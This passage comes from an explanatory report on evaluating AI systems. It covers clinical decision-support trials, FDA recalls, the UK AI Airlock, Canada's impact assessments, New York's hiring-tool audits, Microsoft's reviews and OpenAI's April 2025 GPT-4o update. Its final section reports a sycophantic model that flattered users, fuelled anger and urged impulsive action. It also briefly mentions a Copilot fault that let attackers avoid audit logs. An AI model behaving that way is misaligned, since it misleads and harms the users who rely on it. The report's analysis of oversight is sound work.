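Those figures imply that without the tool, about a third of visits contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, warned in *AI-based clinical support in the real world* that such high starting rates and the unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. The raters also saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care.

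Patients' own reports showed less evidence of benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

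### The randomised trial

PATH, a global health organisation, announced a randomised trial of AI Consult in March 2025 (PATH, 2025). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

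Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). These raw rates can mislead because the share of patients in the AI group varied widely between clinics. At one clinic it was 329 of 353, and at another it was 90 of 675. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The uncertainty interval ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the tool may have helped slightly or not at all.

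Notes in the AI group were again better. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasised better decisions in its title, but the evidence for this came from experts' ratings of the notes.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts judged that 716 of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. This time clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool. They probably missed some of its potential benefit by not acting on good advice.

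Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but the researchers caution that they could not rule out rare harms, and that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The trial could also have missed some benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her detect a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. A missed defect might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days. However, this is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the tool helps in this way.

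### What US device review leaves out

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one legally on sale, meaning it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. For software, tests on stored scans or records may be enough. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that the procedure does not require a prospective study, in which researchers test a device on new patients.

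The FDA requires clinical evidence for the riskiest new devices. But under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a device if the clinicians can check the reasons for its advice. Device review covers safety and effectiveness for a stated purpose, not effects on jobs or access to care.

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised over 1,200 AI devices, according to TechTarget. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lee, Kramer, Sandri and colleagues (2025), examined the 950 authorised up to November 2024. MedTech Dive reported that 60 of these devices were recalled a total of 182 times, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason for a recall was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Companies were more likely to recall devices that had no clinical validation.

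This association has several possible explanations besides validation reducing recalls. Most of the recalls came from publicly traded companies. These companies may sell to more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, and may have larger departments for reporting problems. The invented figures below show how company size alone could produce the association.

| | Without validation | Recalled | With validation | Recalled |
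|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 300 | 30 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Small companies | 100 | 2 (2%) | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| All devices | 400 | 32 (8%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |

Overall, companies recall twice as many of the unvalidated devices, even though validation makes no difference within either type of company. The same pattern could also arise if careful companies both run trials and write better software, or if some kinds of device are harder to validate and also more likely to fail.

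Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company may recall a device to correct a minor fault, while an inaccurate device stays on the market because nobody checks it. Poor accuracy can go unreported for a long time, as it did with the first Epic model.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a separate study of 903 devices, also found more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing, though missing information does not always mean the company ran no study. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high as others, but the interval, from 0.97 to 10.7, is compatible with both no difference and a tenfold one.

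The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures from Lee and colleagues. Tinglong Dai, who led that research, wants the FDA either to require studies on people before clearance or to let approvals expire unless companies supply evidence (Optometry Times, 2025). Expiring approvals would let patients benefit sooner but expose them to untested devices in the meantime. If the FDA introduced either rule for some types of device before others, researchers could compare the two groups of devices to learn much more about whether validation prevents failures.

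### The UK's AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been testing its rules on real products through its AI Airlock, in which companies work with officials and outside experts to find where device regulation does not fit AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the agency chose seven products from 51 applications. Three went through tests in more than one setting, and the other four went through simulation workshops only.

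One of the seven was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Its developer tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then on real consultations. A filter that removed invented content worked in both. The other safeguard was meant to stop people from manipulating the system into going beyond its purpose. It worked well against simulated attacks but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians were not trying to manipulate it.

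Even so, about 39% of real notes went beyond the product's intended purpose when no safeguards were active, and 20% still did with safeguards on. The software might, for instance, move from recording a conversation to influencing a diagnosis, which could require stricter regulation. Testing only for deliberate attacks would have missed most of this problem.

TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use. Workshop participants warned that clinicians may check a reliable system less carefully over time, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. The MHRA therefore recommends that manufacturers monitor whether human checking still works, and suggests tracking, for example, how long clinicians spend on a review and how much they edit.

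The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* makes clear that the companies ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves. The Airlock gives advice on regulation but does not decide whether a product can be released, and the programme report gives no evidence that it has reduced harm to patients. Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the Airlock, found that participants were very satisfied but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. Technical experts thought that testing should last six to 12 months, and stakeholders asked for patients and clinicians to be more involved.

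The programme has begun a third phase, with £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029 (Pharmafile, 2026). Its priorities will depend partly on a national commission on AI in healthcare, whose recommendations the MHRA expected in 2026.

### Delay, cost and wider effects

*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that, among teams introducing models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, silent tests lasted 4.4 months on average and small trials 10.1 months. Every team that reported fewer deaths had run a small trial, but this does not show that the trials saved lives, because teams that never measured deaths could not report a reduction.

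Publication can take longer than the research. Maru and colleagues (2025) found that studies of medical AI took a median of 407 days to report results in a journal. The AI Consult trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, but its results came out about a year later, when GPT-4o was badly out of date. A clinic network that runs its own trial can act on the findings much sooner, so its patients need not wait for publication.

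A trial also withholds a possible benefit from the comparison group. If AI Consult prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, the 4,654 patients treated without it had about 23 avoidable failures. The interval around that estimate runs from 60 failures prevented to five caused. Per patient, the software cost four cents and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, but these figures leave out the cost of developing the tool and training staff.

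A silent trial is usually easy to justify despite these costs, because patients receive their normal care and a hospital can find serious faults within months. Randomised trials are more expensive and make most sense when clinicians cannot judge from their own experience whether a tool is helping, as with AI Consult, where treatment failed for about 1 patient in 50 in each group.

Clinical safety is only one part of social impact, and tests of fairness are relevant to both. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and Kwong and colleagues compared results by postcode. But the Kenyan trial took place in one private network of urban clinics, so it could not show whether rural public clinics would benefit or fall further behind.

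It also could not show what happens to clinicians' skills over several years. Korom and colleagues found an encouraging sign, as the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during their study. Clinicians may have been learning medicine from the tool, or just how to write notes that avoided red alerts. Penda could find out by switching the alerts off for a few weeks and comparing these clinicians' decisions with those of colleagues who had never used the tool.

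## Assessments required by law: Canada's public services and New York's hiring tools

Canadian federal departments that use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a permit or a visa must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before the system goes into use. The AIA is a questionnaire whose answers produce a score for the system's likely effects on people, and its questions are broader than those regulators ask about medical devices. New York City has a narrower rule that requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring tools for bias.

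### The systems Canada's rule covers

The rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and administration. The directive binds departments but is not an act of Parliament. If a department ignores it, the Treasury Board can take any measure that federal financial law allows, but there is no fixed fine.

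The directive applies to any technology, AI or not, that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers résumé filters and tools that summarise a client's file for an officer, but not spam filters or chatbots that only direct people to government websites. It covers a pilot as soon as the output affects real clients, but would not cover a silent trial, where the output does not affect them.

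About 97 federal institutions must comply with the directive. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It also does not apply to systems from before April 2020, unless a department changes them significantly.

### From answers to a score

The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Officials fill it in at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, and they publish the second version on the government's open data portal. The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about protections. Officials must say, for example, whether the system can explain its outputs, how long a decision's effects would last, and whom they consulted.

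The risk answers add up to a raw score, *R*, of at most 169. The protections earn a separate score, *M*, of at most 77. The formula is:

Current score = *R* if *M* is below 80% of 77, or 0.85 × *R* if *M* is 80% or more

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above.

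In this example, an invented department wants software to approve or refuse applications for a disability benefit. Its scores are also invented, but the maximum scores are real.

| Area | Maximum | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including its reasons and the people it serves | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and the environment | 52 | 27 |
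| Data | 55 | 25 |
| **Raw risk score** | **169** | **92** |
| Consultations | 10 | 4 |
| Other protections, such as bias tests and appeals | 67 | 56 |
| **Protection score** | **77** | **60** |

The protection score is 78% of the maximum, so the department gets no deduction. Its current score is 92, or 54% of 169, which puts the project at Level III.

If the department then earns two more points for consultation, its protection score rises to 62, just over 80%. The current score falls to 0.85 × 92 = 78.2, or 46%, and the project drops to Level II. Any project with a raw score between 51% and about 59% can drop a level in the same way. Giving credit for protections is reasonable, since a system with bias tests and a good appeals process is safer than one without them. But two points are a weak reason to remove a set of duties. A deduction that grew gradually with the protection score would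 avoid the sudden drop.

The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If the invented department could not find out how its supplier's algorithm worked, and scored eight fewer risk points as a result, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the project would fall to Level II.

### The duties at each level

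The table gives the main duties in the 2023 text of the directive, which the government has since amended.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
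| Explanation | General account of common results | Individual explanation of each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion |
| Special approval before use | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

If the disability benefit system were rated Level III, it would have to be redesigned so that the software only recommended a decision and a person made it. At Level II, the software could refuse claims by itself.

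Someone outside the department has to approve the system only at Level IV. Below that, the main outside check is expert peer review. A department can replace this review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests allowing one to three months for peer review. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, though the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest. The guide also recommends including people from the groups the system will affect. The department can reject the reviewers' recommendations if it gives reasons.

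Reviewers start by checking the AIA's answers and confirming the impact level. This could catch the errors in the disability example, because Level II projects also need a review. But Level I projects don't, so a department that underestimates a project's risks enough to rate it Level I will avoid the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

### Compliance in Canada

By August 2024, Canadian departments had published 22 algorithmic impact assessments, nearly half of them about systems at the immigration department (Kaye, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*). The government released its first AI Register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions.

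The two counts don't show that only 5% of systems had the required assessment, because they are 15 months apart and the register includes early projects and tools that play no part in administrative decisions. Das and colleagues report that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but internal systems can still fall under the directive. An immigration officer's sorting tool, for example, is internal but affects applicants. If the directive covered just one in ten of the registered systems, about 41 would need an AIA once in use, nearly twice the 2024 count.

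The register is also an imperfect list of existing systems. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* calls it an early version that officials assembled from existing sources, including AIAs, parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. A system that appeared in none of those sources could be missing from both lists. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa noted that AIAs are meant to be on the open data portal "(and some are)" and suggested that the register link to them.

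The timing of publication has also been a problem, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. In 2022 the Secretariat observed that departments published AIAs early and had no duty to revisit them periodically. An early AIA meets the deadline, but the system may change before anyone uses it. The directive's 2023 text therefore requires scheduled updates. Comparing each AIA's publication date with the system's launch date would show how many departments published late.

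The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022) also reports concerns about weak oversight, drawn from the government's own consultation, which included 17 written submissions and a series of meetings. Participants generally supported the proposed amendments, but they said the public had little information on whether departments were complying, and they wanted outside oversight to make sure departments dealt with the risks they had identified. The Secretariat promised to check compliance with the transparency rules through its existing assessments of how well departments are managed.

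Benoit Deshaies, a Treasury Board official who helped oversee the process, told Kaye that the AIAs had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Early ones often came from IT staff, who may know little about human rights or law. Departments can ask his team for advice but don't have to.

### What outsiders learned from an AIA

William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, has criticised the AIA process, but in 2024 he found the assessment of one tool unusually informative. The tool sorts work permit applications from young people abroad. The immigration department had also published its analysis of how the tool treats people of different sexes and ages, a document that lawyers had often requested without success. The analysis showed that an applicant's travel history, country of origin and medical requests affected how the tool categorised the application.

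A lawyer can use this information to advise clients or question a refusal, but it doesn't show that the AIA changed the tool. The best evidence of a change would come from comparing the two AIAs that each department completes, one at the start of design and one before launch. Outsiders usually can't compare them because only the second has to be published. Publishing both, along with the department's reply to its peer reviewers, would take little work and would show which protections the department added between the start of design and launch.

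Evidence about harm may improve under the changes set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Before launch, departments would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. They would also record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule the system. If staff at the invented benefits office overruled 30% of the software's refusals, that would strongly suggest that the original assessment had missed something.

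### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, after two delays. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for an alternative, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

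The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

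The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, the rates are 50% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.90. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination.

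Local Law 144 requires an audit before an employer can use a tool, but it sets no minimum ratio that the tool must meet. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 can keep using it under this law after publishing the result, though the employer may face a case under other discrimination laws. The city hoped that publicity, legal risk and job seekers' choices would push employers towards fairer tools.

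### The search for published audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined job seeker might.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
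| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have hidden their audit in an obscure part of their website, or completed one and withheld it. "Null compliance", the term in the paper's title, means that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

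The employers' answers suggest that the definition matters. Of the 26 that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants later. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings may not apply well to shops and warehouses.

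Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have published only favourable results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

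### What the audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This is less reassuring than the earlier result, but each audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can affect a large share of audits. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use.

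In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated each group's selection rate under extreme assumptions. Let *s* be the number selected from a group, *a* the number who applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The true rate is then between:

*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

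Suppose the tool with a ratio of 0.90 also assessed 400 people of unknown sex. If all 400 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 450/1,400, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If 200 were women, all of them were rejected, and the men's rate did not change, the ratio would be 0.75. Across the real audits that disclosed the missing numbers, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.80 under the first, more extreme assumption. That share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. These are possible values, so they do not show that 28% of the results hid discrimination.

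Some audits did not use data from real applicants. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little of its own, and one set of test scores came from a random number generator. Employers can also pool their data with that of other users of the same software. A company might therefore publish an audit that includes data from few or none of its own applicants.

The standard calculation can also miss differences in who gets selected. For tools that score candidates, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. If two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and one group averages 0.2 standard deviations lower, about 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other will be above the median. The ratio is 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of candidates, the rates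 are about 11.8% and 8.2%, and the ratio falls to 0.70, below the threshold.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. The agency relied on complaints, but applicants usually can't tell whether an employer is using a tool or whether the law covers it.

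In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged enforcement by the city agency responsible for the hiring-tool law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. When they tested the city's 311 line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency's staff had not followed the formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

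The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the agency had become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff. Only a rise in inspections or penalties for hiring tools would show that this law had benefited.

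Even without enforcement, the law made some companies more cautious about using AI. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some New York employers avoided the tools altogether. Applicants may not have been treated more fairly as a result. The employers presumably returned to human screening, and no law requires them to publish how biased that is.

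### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act sets a duty closer to Canada's. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. All of them must describe how they will use the system, who it could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must then report the results to a national regulator. An ordinary private employer does not have to assess a hiring tool this way, although the Act classes such tools as high-risk.

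The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that on 29 June the Council of the EU adopted amendments delaying the high-risk rules. The assessments are now required from 2 December 2027, so there is no record of compliance to compare with Canada's or New York's. The European Disability Forum, quoted in EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*, says the amendments as a whole weaken key protections of fundamental rights.

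### Paperwork, publicity and penalties

Das and colleagues warn that Canada's register could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise", because it lets people see that a system exists without helping them to challenge it. The same concern applies to AIAs, since a department could complete all 106 questions, publish the result and carry on with its original plan.

Defenders of these rules can reply that publication lets other people find what the reviewers missed, and there is some support for this in both places. Tao learned how the immigration department's tool sorted applicants, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems partly because employers had to post their audits. But these readers were lawyers and professional auditors. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 19 pages in unsuccessful searches for an audit, and none of the audits they did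 find explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply.

Publication can also give a company a reason to avoid the process. An employer that posts a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, but if it posts nothing, it risks only a fine. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. If the chance of being caught is 3%, an invented figure, the expected fine is about $16,000, compared with about $274,000 if the chance is 50%. Stronger enforcement could therefore persuade many more employers to publish, but only if the city can establish which tools the law covers. A central list of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would help inspectors notice when an employer stops publishing.

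More penalties would not correct the limits of the audit. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, settled a case about hiring software that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York bias audit would not have measured this age discrimination, because it covers only sex and race. The federal investigation did address it, but too late to prevent those rejections.

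Canada's questionnaire covers a much wider range of effects than New York's law does, and at Levels III and IV Canada requires a person to make the final decision, whether or not anyone complains. But each department scores its own project, and no outside body routinely checks the score of a low-level system. The Secretariat could test how much this matters by having independent experts rescore a random sample of published AIAs, including those at Level I.

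New York could also learn more from its inspections if it chose employers at random. A year later, it could compare inspected employers with those not yet inspected on how many had posted audits and how their tools treated different groups. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) already orders a study of how these tools affect employees. To find out whether applicants are better off, researchers would also need hiring data from employers that stopped using the tools.

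## Reviews inside companies: Microsoft's approvals and OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Canada's directive applies to government departments and New York's law applies to employers, so neither requires a software company to review a new chatbot before launch. Many technology companies have set up their own reviews. Microsoft publishes an account of its process. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of how its review had failed.

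### Two kinds of review at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes two pre-release reviews, one of which covers products and features that use generative AI. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and an automated system assigns requirements based on the level of risk. Staff submitted nearly 2,500 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, or about ten every working day.

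The other review, called Sensitive Uses, is for systems that could do more serious harm. A project needs one if its foreseeable use or misuse could have any of these effects:

- It could greatly affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as software that prioritises patients for healthcare might.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. One example is a safety alert system in a factory.
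- It could restrict human rights. Cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces, for instance, could interfere with the right to assemble.

Microsoft handled more than 450 of these cases in the same 12 months, almost a quarter of the total since 2019. More than 30% involved AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, or similar software. Nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft was building for a particular customer. About a fifth of those, or fewer than 30 cases, were for healthcare and life sciences.

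These triggers cover more social effects than an FDA device review does, because they include rights and opportunities as well as safety. But the sorting starts with the developers' own answers, as it does with Canada's questionnaire, so a project could miss the stricter review if its team fails to foresee a misuse. Microsoft has added quality checks on the sorting but does not report how often they move a project to a higher level of risk.

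### Evidence, decisions and monitoring

Each team must identify, measure and reduce the risks of its system. The evidence includes automated tests and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Microsoft's red team ran more than 100 such operations in 2025. The company also worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons.

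The Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Uses programme and advises the engineers. A council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sits above the office and meets every quarter. Its members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. A board committee also follows the programme.

Microsoft does not say who makes the final decision on an individual case or what happens if a product team rejects the reviewers' advice, so it is hard to tell whether the office can block a launch. The rules are clearer when Microsoft wants to use another company's AI application. Staff cannot go ahead with a use in a restricted category, and must document any remaining risk and their reasons for accepting it.

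After release, Microsoft monitors logs and user feedback. Its security response centre received over 11,000 reports in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one incident, outside researchers found a fault that any checks before launch had missed. Attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving the usual entry in an audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million other log records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault.

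### Copilot Health

Copilot Health is a part of Copilot where people can combine their questions with medical records and data from wearable devices. It went through a Sensitive Uses review because health information is sensitive.

The product team and the Office of Responsible AI focused on the risks that Copilot might rely on poor sources, such as an unknown person's blog, or answer without an essential fact the user had left out. Microsoft gives the example of someone who mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight, a combination that can be a sign of a blood clot.

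Clinical and safety experts helped design automated tests. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The team adopted a published framework for choosing credible sources and added answers written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It also designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. In May 2026 Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected American adults, the population it had studied in its earlier user research.

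Domain stakeholders thus played a large part in the work before launch. Their effect is harder to establish because Microsoft gives no test scores from before and after the changes. The team might also have added follow-up questions without a review, since they are an obvious feature for a health chatbot. Both main risks concern individual answers, so Microsoft would need different evidence to find out whether the product sends more people to doctors unnecessarily or keeps away some who should go.

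The link between a finding and a change is clearer in the tests of MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft image generator. Testers noticed that a request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. The developers made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

### The missing results

Microsoft's totals of 450 and 2,500 count the cases that teams submitted, not the launches that reviewers refused, delayed or changed. A company that approved all 450 proposals unchanged could publish the same figure as one that rejected 20 of its 450 and altered 200.

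Microsoft could publish the number of cases with each outcome, along with a few anonymous examples of refusals, without revealing unreleased products. Even these figures would not include ideas that teams dropped before submitting them.

### What company ethics teams can change

Interviews with people who do this work give a better idea of their influence. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people from February to July 2023 who had worked on AI ethics in the US at eight technology companies. Five of the companies mainly served businesses and three ran social media. The paper does not link interviewees to named companies, so its findings cannot be applied to Microsoft or OpenAI in particular.

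The ethics teams had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem puts little burden on the product team, but fixing it may mean removing a feature or delaying a launch. At one company, the ethics team got a fairness measure into the standard testing platform, then struggled to get anyone to act on the results. A scientist who had three months to work on a major product before its launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the scientist's company had clear ethics guidelines and a defined release process.

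The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive requests because people might misuse the answers, but the product team saw answering them as a selling point. The product team kept the disputed feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

Ethics teams were most successful when the law supported them. One interviewee said a single lawyer could overrule any number of executives by declaring a change legally necessary. Teams also made progress when an ethical problem made the product worse, since businesses do not want a chatbot that invents facts or insults their customers. Managers let the teams intervene more forcefully than usual during elections, public unrest or a scandal in the press.

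Problems outside these categories tended to remain. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic information met resistance because there was too little of it to affect the product's main targets. A product manager said that if fairness would hurt a product's results and there was no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". This is a serious weakness for societal impact reviews, because many harms to society are legal, fall on small groups or do not reduce sales.

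Some changes were superficial. Before publicly demonstrating new products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms that broke other systems. People at different companies also said that some generative AI faults reported in the news after launch were known before launch.

Several interviewees did not want more power and thought product managers should decide, because they also had to consider the cost and the benefits to users. One agreed with releasing a new technology as an openly experimental product, even though it would make mistakes. Formal procedures also helped, because product teams that expected a review had to think about harms in advance, and some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question selective data. Reviewers could then insist on essential changes before release and schedule others for later versions.

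Ahlawat and colleagues did not interview the product managers on the other side of these disputes, who might have described them differently. Several interviewees had lost their jobs in layoffs, which could have made them more critical or more willing to speak freely. The interviews explain how reviews fail or succeed, but cannot show what share of products reviews change.

### The April 2025 update

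At OpenAI, reviewers had doubts about a planned update to GPT-4o, but data from users was favourable. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks before the launch.

| Check | What it examined | What happened |
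|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation and personality, on prepared questions | Results were generally good |
| Spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | They did not stop the launch |
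| A/B test | Ratings and usage among a small group who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them whatever they say. OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Testers who had doubts complained about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified flattery as the problem.

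Some testers felt uneasy about the update, but it had scored well, and OpenAI chose to launch it. The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and was available to all of them the next day. Besides flattering people, the model reinforced their doubts and negative emotions, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

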